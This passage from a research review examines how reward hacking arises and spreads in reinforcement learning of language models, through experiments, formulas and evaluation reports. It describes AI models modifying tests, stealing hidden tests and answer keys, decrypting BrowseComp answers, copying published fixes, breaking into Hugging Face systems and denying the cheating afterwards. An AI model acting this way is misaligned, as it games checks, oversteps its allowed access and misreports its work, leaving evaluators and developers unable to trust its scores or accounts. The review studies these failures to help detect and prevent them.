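so training now favours the claimed proof, provided the policy still produces it. In one of the two runs with this pair, the claimed proof took over 20 steps later. In the other run it had disappeared from the policy's answers by then, and the "advanced algorithms" string stayed dominant, even though the claimed proof had been more common at the start of that run.

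The starting policy therefore has the most influence over which exploit comes first, while the judge's acceptance rates matter more as training continues. A local search can move from one exploit to a more rewarding one, but it can also lose the better one by chance. A developer who checks a run soon after exploitation begins may not see the exploit the run ends with.

### How a few cheating examples return

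Lyu and colleagues planted their patterns deliberately, but ordinary training data can contain such patterns by accident. In the *Countdown-Code* experiment by Khalifa and colleagues, about 1.2% of the o4-mini puzzle solutions used as training data contained cheating, which was enough for some models to learn to cheat from reward.

The cheating examples got into the training data because the researchers used a common filter, keeping every solution that passed its test. When o4-mini couldn't solve a puzzle, it had sometimes rewritten the test to make it pass. After fine-tuning, the models still cheated close to 0% of the time, so a quick check might have found no cheating. Reinforcement learning then raised the rate within 100 steps, and one model eventually cheated in 96% of its answers. If a model reproduced the 1.2% share exactly and its cheats always worked, it would be rewarded for cheating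 about three times in every 256 attempts, which is above the level at which planted patterns took over in the mathematics experiment.

Khalifa and colleagues also varied the share of cheating examples while keeping the total at 2,000. Llama-3.2-3B ended up cheating about 80% of the time with shares of 5%, 10% and 20%, but it reached that rate sooner when the share was higher. After fine-tuning on the original data, the same model had cheated less than 20% of the time. A 5% share of 2,000 is 100 examples, fewer than the original data contained, so the share of cheating examples seems to have mattered more than their number. But the original dataset also differed in total size, which could have affected the result in other ways.

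Fine-tuning could even reduce cheating. Qwen2.5-3B had learned to cheat about 60% of the time from reward alone, but it levelled off at about 19% after fine-tuning on the set in which 5% of the examples showed cheating. The other 95% showed how to solve the puzzles honestly, which may have made the model more likely to produce correct solutions from the start.

The cheating also spread to other tasks. On HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's share of cheating among solutions that passed the visible tests rose from 4% before this training to 41% afterwards. The model now cheated by writing code that returned the answers the visible tests expected, rather than by rewriting the test file. Learning one exploit had made it more likely to use another, so a propensity measured before training can soon be out of date.

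### What exposure leaves out

The mathematics experiment used one small policy, problems with whole-number answers, and 14 known patterns. A larger model might find a pattern that nobody has thought to measure. The experiment also planted complete exploits in the policy, so it tested which of them reward would amplify but not how a policy comes to produce an exploit. The policies studied by Huang and colleagues and by Zhao and colleagues found empty answers, which shows that a policy can sometimes find rare patterns without planting.

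The threshold of 1.92 rewarded answers per step doesn't carry over to other training settings either. Prime Intellect also rewarded its model for using particular words in stories about an ancient forest. "Tuesday" appeared in 0.16% of stories before training, or about 0.2 rewarded answers per step, and in almost half after 100 steps. "Midnight" started at 1.56% and reached half in 18 steps, while "forgotten" started at 7.81% and took 11. A fivefold higher propensity therefore shortened the wait by less than half, a much weaker effect than in the mathematics runs.

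The starting rate for "Tuesday" is uncertain. Prime Intellect's percentages all match whole-number counts out of 640 stories, which suggests that the word appeared only once. A pattern absent from 4,000 answers could still have an exposure of up to 0.19 with 256 rollouts per step, about the same as for "Tuesday".

EleutherAI tried to estimate such rare behaviour without waiting for it to appear. It started the model's reasoning with words that might lead to an exploit, measured how often the model then exploited the problem, and corrected for how unlikely the model was to start that way on its own. At the first checkpoint, this method gave a rate of about 3 in a billion, while direct sampling gave about 3 in 10,000. Most early exploits came from ordinary reasoning, which the method hardly sampled. The trend in the estimates did predict which types of exploit would emerge, but mostly by distinguishing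 a model trained on exploits from models trained on other data.

Deng and colleagues used their simulator to reorder the same coding problems in ways that would delay hacking. In real training runs, half of the answers became hacks an average of 97% later with these orders than with four ordinary ones. Reordering the problems does not change how often the starting model hacks them, so exposure alone could not have predicted the delay.

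Deng and colleagues also studied a loophole that rewarded code for passing a few visible examples. Among the wrong programs that passed, ordinary faulty attempts were much more common than programs that simply listed the expected outputs, but the programs that listed outputs eventually dominated training. The faulty attempts would have had the higher exposure if counted as a single pattern, but they were many different mistakes, and a mistake that happens to pass on one problem may fail on the next.

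## Wrong answers that are accepted on many prompts

The universality of a wrong response is the share of training prompts on which the verifier accepts it. A program that switches off the grader passes on every coding problem, unlike a program with an ordinary bug that one problem's tests happen to miss. Differences in universality may help explain why researchers who trained language models against flawed verifiers have reached opposite conclusions. Some found that the trained model had inherited its exploits from the base model (the model before reinforcement learning), while others found that training made exploits far more common.

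### Inherited or amplified?

The inheritance account draws on Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, which compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and visual problems. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models solved more problems when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. The base models also gave high probability to the trained models' answers. Yue and colleagues concluded that training mostly reweights what a model can already produce. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training with a curriculum can go beyond the base model. Yue and colleagues studied correct reasoning, but if they are right, exploits should come from the base model too.

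In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 short programming tasks and rewarded it for passing each task's original tests, about three per task. Zhang used a larger set of about a hundred tests per task to identify suspect programs, which made up 14.5% of rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. The share didn't grow in two other model families either, even when Zhang doubled the length of training to 800 steps.

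The reward sometimes favoured wrong code. In about 12% of the groups with at least one accepted program, every accepted program failed the larger test set. But the untrained models already produced the same wrong outputs. Zhang also checked the suspect programs and found that only about half were really wrong, because the larger test set also had faults.

The amplification account has equally direct evidence. Khalifa and colleagues saw cheating grow from about 1.2% of a model's training examples to 96% of its answers. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, trained models to work out a general rule from examples. When the verifier checked only the given examples, training produced shortcuts that fitted the examples without capturing the rule. The shortcuts disappeared when answers also had to work on a logically equivalent version of the task.

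### What stays fixed at the optimum

A mathematical result supports the inheritance account. Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward to keep the policy close to the base model. Training then tries to maximize

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π is the policy, π₀ is the base model, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The number β sets the weight of the penalty. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, describe the policy that maximizes this objective:

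π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here r(x, y) is the reward for response y to prompt x, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. If the verifier gives every accepted response to a prompt a reward of 1, the formula multiplies their probabilities by the same factor. The ratio between the probabilities of any two accepted responses is therefore the same as in the base model.

Suppose the base model answers a problem correctly 40% of the time and gives a wrong answer that the verifier accepts 10% of the time. The verifier rejects everything else.

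| Response | Base model | Optimum with β = 0.5 | Optimum as β approaches 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 40% | 70% | 80% |
| Wrong but accepted | 10% | 18% | 20% |
| Rejected | 50% | 12% | 0% |

The accepted wrong answer and the correct answer become more common at the same rate, so the wrong one always makes up a fifth of accepted answers. With a very small penalty, the optimum is what a developer would get by sampling from the base model and discarding every rejected answer.

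Inheriting the base model's ratio of exploits to correct answers can be harmful. If the base model solves a hard problem once in a million attempts and exploits the verifier once in a thousand, exploits outnumber correct answers a thousand to one. With a small enough penalty, the optimal policy would exploit the verifier on almost every attempt.

The ratios are also fixed only within each prompt. Suppose the verifier accepts 90% of the base model's answers to an easy problem, and a tenth of those accepted answers are wrong. On a hard problem it accepts 10%, and half of those are wrong. Wrong answers then make up 14% of all accepted answers. If the acceptance rate rises to 100% on both problems, wrong answers make up 30%, although neither problem's ratio has changed. A rising share of exploits across a whole training run therefore doesn't prove that training has amplified them.

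### Why training departs from the optimum

Real training takes small gradient steps rather than jumping to this optimum. It often uses little or no penalty, and it uses the same parameters for every prompt. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) studies how these differences change the result.

Even on a single prompt with its own parameters, the ratio between two accepted answers need not stay fixed. In a simple policy with one adjustable weight per answer, the logarithm of the ratio changes at a rate proportional to

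(π₁ − π₂)(1 − V)

where π₁ and π₂ are the two answers' probabilities and V is the pass rate, the share of answers that the verifier accepts. The more common answer pulls further ahead. In the example above, the correct answer starts out four times as common as the accepted wrong one, so training would widen its lead.

Shared parameters add an effect across prompts. Suppose a model is learning to multiply and gives the wrong answer 73 equally often on every prompt. On prompts where the verifier accepts 73, the answer earns 1 − V more than average, so training makes it more likely. On prompts where the verifier rejects 73, it earns V less than average, so training makes it less likely. Because the same parameters produce 73 everywhere, each of these updates also affects the other prompts. If universality is u and the updates carry over equally well between all prompts, the net push on 73 is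 proportional to

u(1 − V) − (1 − u)V = u − V

Correct answers get much less of this help from other prompts, because they mostly differ from one prompt to the next.

Training therefore pushes the wrong answer up if the share of prompts on which it is accepted exceeds the pass rate. With a pass rate of 50%, the push is +0.5 for an answer accepted on all prompts and about −0.48 for one accepted on a single prompt out of 64. The pass rate usually rises during training, so an answer accepted on three quarters of prompts could spread at first and then decline.

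The formula is only a rough guide. Li and colleagues compared a slightly corrected version with the exact effect of other prompts in their experiment, and it predicted the direction correctly for 53% of individual prompts, which is about chance. A version that used the measured probabilities and the measured carry-over between prompts was correct for 70%. Other effects of sharing parameters were about as large as the one the formula describes.

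### Sixty-four multiplication problems

Li and colleagues tested the idea on a model small enough that they could calculate the probability of every possible answer. The prompts were the 64 multiplications of two digits from 2 to 9, and the possible answers were the 100 strings from "00" to "99".

On every prompt, the verifier accepted the correct answer and exactly one wrong answer. The researchers varied how many prompts shared the same wrong answer, from one to all 64, which changed its universality without changing the number of verifier errors. They planted the wrong answers by including a small share of them in the base model's training data.

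The hack fraction is the probability that an accepted answer is wrong, averaged over prompts. It was 0.128 in the base model and would have been the same at the regularized optimum. After 400 training steps, it had fallen to 0.025 when each wrong answer was accepted on only one prompt, but it averaged 0.160 when all 64 prompts accepted the same wrong answer.

That last average is weak evidence of amplification. Nine of the ten random seeds ended between 0.02 and 0.22, and the tenth reached 0.56. Without the tenth, the average would be about 0.11. Five of the ten finished below the starting value.

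The results also depended heavily on the learning rate. The researchers had used the smallest rate that brought the verifier's reward to within 0.001 of the best. For the universal wrong answer, that rate was 0.001. The table shows how the hack fraction changed at other rates. In the exact-gradient runs, the program averaged over all 100 answers instead of sampling some of them.

| Method | Learning rate | Change when one prompt accepts each wrong answer | Change when all 64 accept the same one | Seeds that rose when all 64 accept it |
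|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact gradient | 0.0003 | −0.103 | −0.051 | 2 of 10 |
| Exact gradient | 0.001 | −0.102 | +0.028 | 5 of 10 |
| Exact gradient | 0.003 | −0.098 | +0.600 | 10 of 10 |
| Exact gradient | 0.01 | +0.210 | +0.869 | 10 of 10 |
| Sampled GRPO | 0.0003 | −0.102 | −0.032 | 3 of 10 |
| Sampled GRPO | 0.001 | −0.098 | +0.623 | 10 of 10 |
| Sampled GRPO | 0.003 | −0.077 | +0.869 | 10 of 10 |

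At every learning rate in the table, the hack fraction ended higher when all the prompts shared a wrong answer, but the learning rate determined whether it ended above or below its starting value. A developer watching only the reward would have missed this, because with the universal wrong answer the verifier's reward ended at 0.996 or higher in all seven rows, whether the model was mostly multiplying correctly or mostly giving the wrong answer.

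To check that shared parameters were responsible, the researchers gave each prompt its own copy of the same base model and trained all the copies for the same number of steps. Universality now made almost no difference. When all 64 prompts accepted the same wrong answer, the hack fraction fell by 0.090, and 95.9% of answers were correct.

Wrong answers fell nearly as much in the separate copies, probably because correct answers were usually more common to begin with, so sharing wasn't the main reason for the drop to 0.025. Sharing had a clearer effect on the odds of a wrong answer against the correct one. Compared with the copies, it cut the typical odds by nearly two thirds when each wrong answer was accepted on only one prompt, and raised them about eightfold when the same wrong answer was accepted on all 64.

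Whether training suppresses a wrong answer also depends on which prompts the model gives it on. In the main experiment, the base model had learned to give each wrong answer mostly on the prompts that accepted it. In another test, the researchers trained a base model to give one wrong answer about equally often on every prompt, and then changed only which prompts accepted it. Training suppressed this answer even when half of the prompts accepted it, because the model kept giving it on the other half and getting no reward. Universality is therefore only a rough substitute for a more useful measure, the share of the model's uses of a wrong answer that occur on prompts that accept it.

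### Falling short of the optimum can mean more exploits

Stopping short of the optimum can protect against loopholes, but in the multiplication experiment it sometimes led to more hacking. The regularized optimum would have kept the hack fraction at 0.128, but training with exact gradients, a learning rate of 0.003 and a universal wrong answer raised it to roughly 0.73. Training can therefore amplify an exploit even when the optimum would not.

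The comparison depends on whether the optimum is defined with or without the penalty. Without it, any policy whose answers are always accepted is optimal, whether it multiplies correctly or always gives the accepted wrong answer. The penalty makes one of these policies better than the others, but training with small steps and shared parameters may reach a different one.

A penalty for moving away from the base model can make the trained policy worse. When each wrong answer was accepted on only one prompt, ordinary training nearly eliminated the exploits. With a strong penalty (β = 0.3), the hack fraction ended at its starting value and accuracy was 82.1% instead of 97.8%, because the policy stayed close to a base model that already produced the exploits.

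Whether a wrong answer is accepted on every prompt also affects which loophole is worth fixing first. Li and colleagues trained a base model with a verifier that accepted two wrong answers on each prompt, one shared by all prompts and one specific to that prompt. They then compared a patch for the shared answer with a patch for the 64 prompt-specific answers. Both patches removed the same number of verifier errors.

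At a learning rate of 0.001, accuracy reached 98.7% after the universal patch and 90.9% after the other patch. The gap was nearly as large when each prompt had its own parameters, so sharing parameters across prompts may have had little to do with it. At a learning rate of 0.003, the gap was 38 percentage points, and sharing seemed to account for most of it. A developer who only counted errors would have rated the two patches equally.

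These results come from an experiment with a 101,706-parameter model, 64 prompts and two-digit answers. The researchers planted the wrong answers, so the experiment can't show how a model would discover them. They also counted answers as the same only if the digits matched exactly, but a language model's exploit can be a habit that produces different text on each prompt.

Li and colleagues suggest that the studies might conflict because they differ in universality, meaning whether a loophole works on many prompts. In Zhang's experiment, each weak test suite accepted wrong programs for one task, whereas some of Khalifa and colleagues' models rewrote the test file, which works on every puzzle. Each of EleutherAI's 26 types of loophole also worked on only some of the problems, and its models barely used them.

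Nobody has measured how widely the wrong answers were accepted in those studies, and wide acceptance can't be the whole explanation. The errors in Zhang's study held steady, whereas the narrowly accepted answers in the multiplication experiment usually declined. Six of Khalifa and colleagues' eight original models never learned to cheat from reward alone, although cheating would have worked on every puzzle. An exploit still has to occur often enough for training to reinforce it.

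### Which errors grow in language models

In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) strongly amplified an exploit that was a general habit, copying a hint in the prompt. They asked a language model with half a billion parameters to replace digits according to rules, but their verifier checked only the last two digits. Every prompt included a hint that was correct in those two digits but wrong in earlier ones, so copying it always earned the reward.

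Before reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned the model on equal numbers of correct answers and copied hints, along with some answers that the verifier would reject. If the model reproduced that mix and reinforcement learning had preserved the ratio, about half of the accepted answers would have been correct. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of answers to new prompts, and only 2.2% were correct. Copying had an advantage on every prompt, but it may also have become more common because it is easier than applying the rules.

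Even an exploit that works on every prompt can disappear, however. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on sums of decimal numbers with a verifier that accepted any answer containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model added it to mostly correct working, and its accuracy improved but levelled off early. With "python", the model wrote something that looked like code and made up the output, and its accuracy fell almost to zero.

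The researchers then repeated the experiment with many short phrases. The outcome depended mostly on how often the base model already used the phrase and whether its answers containing the phrase tended to be correct. Common phrases that went with wrong answers caused accuracy to collapse. Rarer phrases spread if they went with correct answers and faded if they went with wrong ones, even though the verifier rewarded every answer that contained them. Rewards for correct answers presumably pushed the model away from the phrases that faded faster than the loophole reinforced them.

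The verifier's overall error rate did not reliably predict how much the model's accuracy suffered. In one test, the verifier accepted answers within a certain distance of the correct number on either side. When Egashira and colleagues allowed errors on only one side, the verifier accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but the model ended up less accurate, probably because it learned to err consistently in that direction.

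Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) found in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* that it also matters whether a verifier ranks answers correctly. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain why a security policy had allowed or blocked a request, in a setting where they could calculate exactly which facts had determined the decision. One verifier rewarded explanations that cited enough facts to justify the decision but didn't penalize them for citing irrelevant facts. The model learned to cite nearly every fact. The verifier's score reached 0.940, while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667.

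A verifier missing one of the policy's rules did little harm. It often gave the wrong score, but it still ranked explanations in nearly the right order, which matters most in GRPO-style training. When Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the experiments with different software and models, the model again padded its explanations, but the damage was less than half as large. They tested several possible reasons for the difference, including the numerical precision of the model's weights and the number of parameters they trained, but none explained it.

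## Language models that look for exploits while they work

In the multiplication and mathematics experiments, the model wrote an answer and received a score without ever seeing the scoring program. An agent, meaning a language model that can run commands and read the results over many steps, may be able to read that program. For example, the verifier with the forty-character string gives full reward to any response that contains it. With 60 possible characters at each position, a policy typing at random has about a one in 10⁷¹ chance of producing the string, but an agent that can open the verifier's source file can copy it.

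In run-time search, a trained model looks for an exploit by reasoning and experimenting while it works on one task. Its parameters stay fixed during the search, and only its input text changes as it adds notes, opens files and reads error messages. The model can therefore find an exploit that no training run rewarded. Reports on reward hacking often don't distinguish run-time search from training.

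### How a long exploit becomes likely

The probability that a policy produces a whole sequence of actions is the product of the probabilities of its steps:

π(a₁, …, aₙ) = Π π(aₜ | hₜ)

Here aₜ is the action at step t, and hₜ is everything the model has read and written before that action. Suppose an agent opens the verifier's file in 2% of its attempts and copies the string in a tenth of those, which almost always works. The exploit then occurs in about 0.2% of attempts, or about once every two training steps with 256 rollouts per step. Training can now find a string it would never have found by chance, even though the verifier and its loophole haven't changed.

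Retrying helps too. If a trick works one time in fifty and the agent can see whether it worked, forty independent tries succeed with probability

1 − 0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 0.55

Real tries are not independent. An agent will succeed more often than it would with independent tries if it uses error messages to correct its next try, and less often if it keeps repeating the same mistake.

This requires only that training has made the separate steps likely, such as reading unfamiliar files and trying again after a failure. Training also rewards those steps when the model works honestly. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI describes part of the reinforcement learning for its o3 model, before any safety training. The model reasoned more and more about how its work might be graded or monitored, and it more often searched its surroundings for a grader it assumed existed.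 In one test environment, this reasoning became more common while the total length of the reasoning stayed about the same. Over the same period, the rate of successful reward hacking that OpenAI observed in training remained very low.

A model's habit of looking for a grader can apparently grow even when little successful cheating reinforces it. OpenAI suggests that thinking about how a task is scored generally helps a model score well. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a large run has so many rollouts that even a very low rate of successful hacking could mean many rewarded hacks, and nobody can count the hacks that went unnoticed.

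### Instructions not to cheat

In 2025 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported on models that look for exploits while they work. According to NIST, the US government's standards institute, METR saw models modify tests or scoring code and obtain existing answers that the scorer used for checking. METR also tried telling a model not to do this. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reproduces the results.

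| Instruction added to the prompt | Reward hacking |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the task's designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| Take no shortcuts, because Alzheimer's researchers will use the script | 70% |

Every figure is a multiple of 5%, which is consistent with 20 attempts per prompt. If that is right, the gap between 80% and 70% is only two attempts, too few to show that any of the instructions helped. But none of them came close to stopping the behaviour. The wording of the last prompt suggests that the task was to speed up a training program, so the 80% rate is weak evidence of how often the model hacked on other tasks.

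A larger test, *BAITBENCH* (2026), had much the same result. It gave agents machine-learning tasks with optional, invalid shortcuts planted in them, and in half of the runs told them not to rely on strategies that would generalize badly. The warning lowered the hacking rate by 6.2 percentage points, from a base above 50%, though DeepSeek V4 Pro hacked 8.3 points more often with the warning. Hacking rates varied far more by task than with the warning, from 16.3% on one kind of task to 82.5% on another.

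### Attempts on hidden tests

METR's report on February and March 2026 gives another figure of about 80%, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to Rogero, the model tried to reward hack in that share of its attempts at tasks from an early version of MirrorCode, using various elaborate methods to steal the grading rubric from the testing software. MirrorCode, which Epoch AI developed with METR, asks a model to rebuild an entire program without seeing its source code. The new program's output must match the original's exactly, including on tests the model can't see, so doing the task honestly takes a lot of work.

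The 80% counts attempts, which can far outnumber successes. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) audited agents on 20 very long software tasks and found at least one attempted hack on 15 of them. Several attempts took 30 to 40 steps or more, but no agent submitted an exploit that earned reward. If these had been training runs, there would have been no successful hack to reinforce.

The same audit found that attempted exploits used between 5% and 45% as many tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) as honest work on the same task. An exploit that takes forty steps can still be a shortcut for an agent facing days' worth of programming, though a random mutation would be unlikely to reach it.

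In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected a higher rate of cheating than for any public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR defined cheating as improving the score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using strategies that the task disallowed. On one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

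The model cheated so much that METR could not say how capable it was. METR was trying to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
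| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the tests' reliable range |

Sol must have cheated in every attempt at several of the most informative long tasks, because discarding the cheating attempts left no data for them. This is loosely consistent with the overwritable test function result, where hacking developed most easily on problems the model could rarely solve. The two cases may differ because Sol may have been able to do some of the long tasks honestly and never tried.

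In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on tests they were taking.

### A model that recognised its benchmark

The longest run-time search for an exploit that anyone has documented step by step comes from BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 had sometimes identified the benchmark it was being tested on and then tried to find the answer key.

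The Decoder describes one search in which the model started with legitimate research, began to suspect that the question came from a test, and worked through a list of benchmarks it knew. It ruled out one called GAIA after checking 122 of its questions, and sent sub-agents (further model instances with narrower jobs) to track down BrowseComp. The answers were encrypted, but the method and the password were in public source code, and the model wrote its own program to decrypt them. When its web tool couldn't read the file, it found another copy on Hugging Face and decrypted all 1,266 answers.

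It is very unlikely that any training task had rewarded this particular sequence. But a good research agent takes most of these steps anyway, like narrowing down a source or finding a mirror of a broken file. The model could also check each step before going on to the next, whereas in the example of the exploit that needed five mutations, selection could not favor a variant for having three of them.

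The search usually failed. Rogero reports that Anthropic counted two successful recoveries and sixteen failed attempts, in separate runs. The effect on the benchmark score was small. After Anthropic improved its detection, it flagged 11 unintended solutions of any kind in the results for its multi-agent setup. It blocked the leaks and reran those questions, and the model still got 8 of the 11 right, so the score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%.

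### Looking up the fix

SWE-bench Pro tests whether agents can make changes to real software. It draws its tasks from the history of real projects, so the correct change is often already public and unencrypted, which makes it much easier to retrieve. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain describes a June 2026 audit by Cursor, which makes a coding tool. Cursor had a model read 731 records of Claude Opus 4.8 working on the benchmark, without telling it which attempts had passed. According to OpenAI, the benchmark's public set has 731 tasks, so this was probably one attempt at each.

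The auditor judged that 63% of the successful attempts had retrieved the fix instead of deriving it. In 57% of all attempts, Opus found the accepted change or the corrected file on the web and copied it almost word for word. In 9%, it searched the project's stored history, which came with the task and included the later commit that fixed the bug.

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) checked model judges against human review on programming tasks and found them highly effective in unambiguous cases. Copying a published fix word for word is a very clear case, so a model can probably be trusted to judge it.

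Cursor then reran the benchmark with the project history removed and nearly all internet access blocked. Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. If the audited attempts passed at the same 87.1% rate, retrieval accounted for about

0.63 × 87.1 ≈ 55

percentage points of the original score, and yet blocking it cost only 14. The model could apparently solve about three quarters of those tasks by itself. That is close to the 8 in 11 from BrowseComp, although the agreement may be a coincidence. In both cases the model mostly took the answer to questions it could have got right without it. Being stuck on a task is therefore not a precondition for run-time search. It may be enough that the answer is cheap to get.

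An accident in the set-up prompted one agent's search. The agent tried to reproduce a 2019 bug in jq, a small data-processing program, but couldn't because the machine's copy of jq was newer than the fix. It concluded that someone had already fixed the bug and went looking for the fix.

Jain also gives results for the same models at different effort settings, which control how much work a model puts into each task. The table shows how many percentage points each lost on SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark, when Cursor blocked access to the history and the web.

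| Effort setting | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5.2 | 3.3 | – |
| Medium | 4.0 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| High | 3.8 | 3.7 | 2.6 |
| Extra high | 8.2 | 5.1 | 3.4 |
| Maximum | 9.1 | 4.3 | – |

The losses are larger at the top settings than at the lower ones. Each column covers a single model, so training can't explain the difference, and more search at run time is the obvious candidate. The evidence is only suggestive, because differences of a point or two are probably noise, retrieving a fix that the model could have written anyway doesn't change the score, and Opus 4.6 lost less than a point at both settings shown. Cursor also sells a competing model, Composer 2.5, but that model lost 20.7 points on SWE-bench Pro, more than any other in the comparison, so the results don't favor Cursor's own product.

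Prompts changed the behaviour as well. Cursor saw more hacking attempts when it told the model to keep working without stopping.

### Misread instructions

A programmer who looked up a published fix at work would be doing the job well. Looking one up is cheating on the benchmark only because the designers wanted to measure something else. The agent may not have known that, so some of the cases could be misunderstandings.

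NIST counts a solution as cheating on an evaluation if it violates the evaluator's intent, even if the model broke no explicit rule and whether or not it realised, or should have realised, that the solution was unwelcome. Such solutions count because the score then no longer measures what the evaluator thinks it measures. They can also penalise models that stick to the spirit of the instructions. Specification gaming depends on the designer's intent too. But counting cases this way groups models that missed a rule with models that ignored one.

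*Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* (Hoang, 2026) repeated an earlier test in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had to play against a strong chess program. The prompt described the task as an evaluation of "your ability to play chess", and only a win scored. Stockfish, a chess engine far better than any human, was available on the machine. Astra used it in all 20 games, won 19 and drew one, and never mentioned the engine in its final report.

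Hoang then linked the words "your own ability" to a short file. The file defined them as what the model could work out through its own knowledge, understanding and reasoning, and did not mention engines or forbid any tool. Astra read the definition at the start of each of five games, never used the engine, and lost all five. If the definition had made no difference, the chance that the engine-free games would be exactly those five would be one in 53,130.

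A much smaller change worked nearly as well. Hoang tried 41 versions of the prompt three times each, then ran the five most promising in ten new games apiece. Asking about the model's "own reasoning" instead of its "ability", with no definition, reduced engine use to 1 game in 10. With a file containing only the words "Your own knowledge.", the model used the engine in 3 games out of 10.

Hoang concludes that the original result is weak evidence that Astra knowingly broke a rule it understood, and that seems right. The result also doesn't show that Astra innocently misread the prompt, because a model that obeys explicit limits and takes any advantage they allow would have behaved the same way. The commenter Brendan Long pointed out that Hoang could try different phrasings until one worked, whereas someone relying on an AI system has to get the wording right beforehand.

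Ambiguity does not explain some of the other cases well. Sol smuggled out the hidden tests for a programming task, and it is hard to read the task as inviting that. METR's prompts in 2025 explicitly told the model not to cheat, and it kept hacking. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, July 2026) reported that all five models in a UK government test had cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most did not admit it when asked. A model that didn't regard its behaviour as cheating might also say no, so the denials are weaker evidence of knowing deception than they seem.

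Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic built impossible versions of common benchmarks, which no honest solution could pass, so any pass means the model cheated. NIST reports that some leading models cheated on these versions in a majority of cases.

It is therefore risky to apply a rate from one test to another. Astra used the engine in all of Hoang's first twenty games. A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, gamed only 0.8% of the scenarios in a December 2026 test by the security company Gray Swan, against 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan used 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeated each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). The low figure for a leading model suggests that a model can be able to search for exploits without being inclined to, as EleutherAI had found with its much smaller models. *EvalSafetyGap*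 (2026) advises against pooling such rates and recommends that reports state the number of runs, who or what judged them, and whether the behaviour persists once the loophole is closed.

### Run-time search inside a training run

None of these evaluations trained the model. Opus 4.6 decrypted the BrowseComp answers without any gradient steps that rewarded partial versions of the exploit, whereas such steps presumably taught the boat to circle its lagoon. Describing both exploits as things that "training found" makes local search look more powerful than the evidence supports. The benchmark cases are not direct evidence for or against the hypothesis that local search finds almost any loophole that exists.

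These results also don't rule out training as a cause. A model that searches a project's history for the fix may have been rewarded for doing that on similar tasks, and developers seldom publish enough about their training environments for outsiders to check. Researchers would need to compare versions of a model to learn whether training makes such behaviour more common, because they can't determine that by testing one finished model.

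But developers also train agents on long tasks with files, tools and sometimes the web, and a model can search for exploits there just as it does in an evaluation. Suppose that the two successful BrowseComp recoveries came from one pass through the 1,266 questions. (Anthropic's count may cover more runs than that, which would make the rate lower.) If a developer used the same questions for training, with 256 rollouts per step and the answer key still within reach, the expected number of successful recoveries per step would be

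256 × 2 / 1,266 ≈ 0.4

at the start. Qwen3-4B began with about 0.23 hacks and attempts per step when it learned to overwrite its test function. The BrowseComp exploit would also work on every question, since a single decryption exposes the whole key. So an exploit dozens of steps long, which a model had to discover by reasoning, could start out about as common as one that a small model learned in under a hundred training steps.

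This changes what it means for an exploit to be near. Lyu and colleagues could measure propensity by sampling 4,000 short answers and looking for known patterns. Measuring it for an agent would take many complete attempts, with the same tools and files the agent will have in training, and a judge that can recognise tricks nobody has listed. Nearness also depends on the agent's environment, not just its starting policy. Cursor put the published fixes out of reach by deleting a folder and closing a network connection, without changing the model.

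## Large training runs and successive model generations

A larger training run samples more behaviour, and a more capable model is better at finding exploits during a task, so exploitation might grow with scale. It often does when researchers leave a known loophole open and increase only the size of the model or the amount of reinforcement learning. The trend across successive commercial models is much less clear, because developers also repair their training environments and train against cheating.

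### Larger networks with flawed rewards

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) made an early systematic attempt to measure how scale affects specification gaming. They tested agents in simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy and insulin dosing for a diabetic patient, and in the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed rewards for these tasks and kept a separate true reward for evaluation. They then made the agents more capable with larger networks, longer training, finer control or better observations. More capable agents often earned more of the flawed reward and less of the true one.

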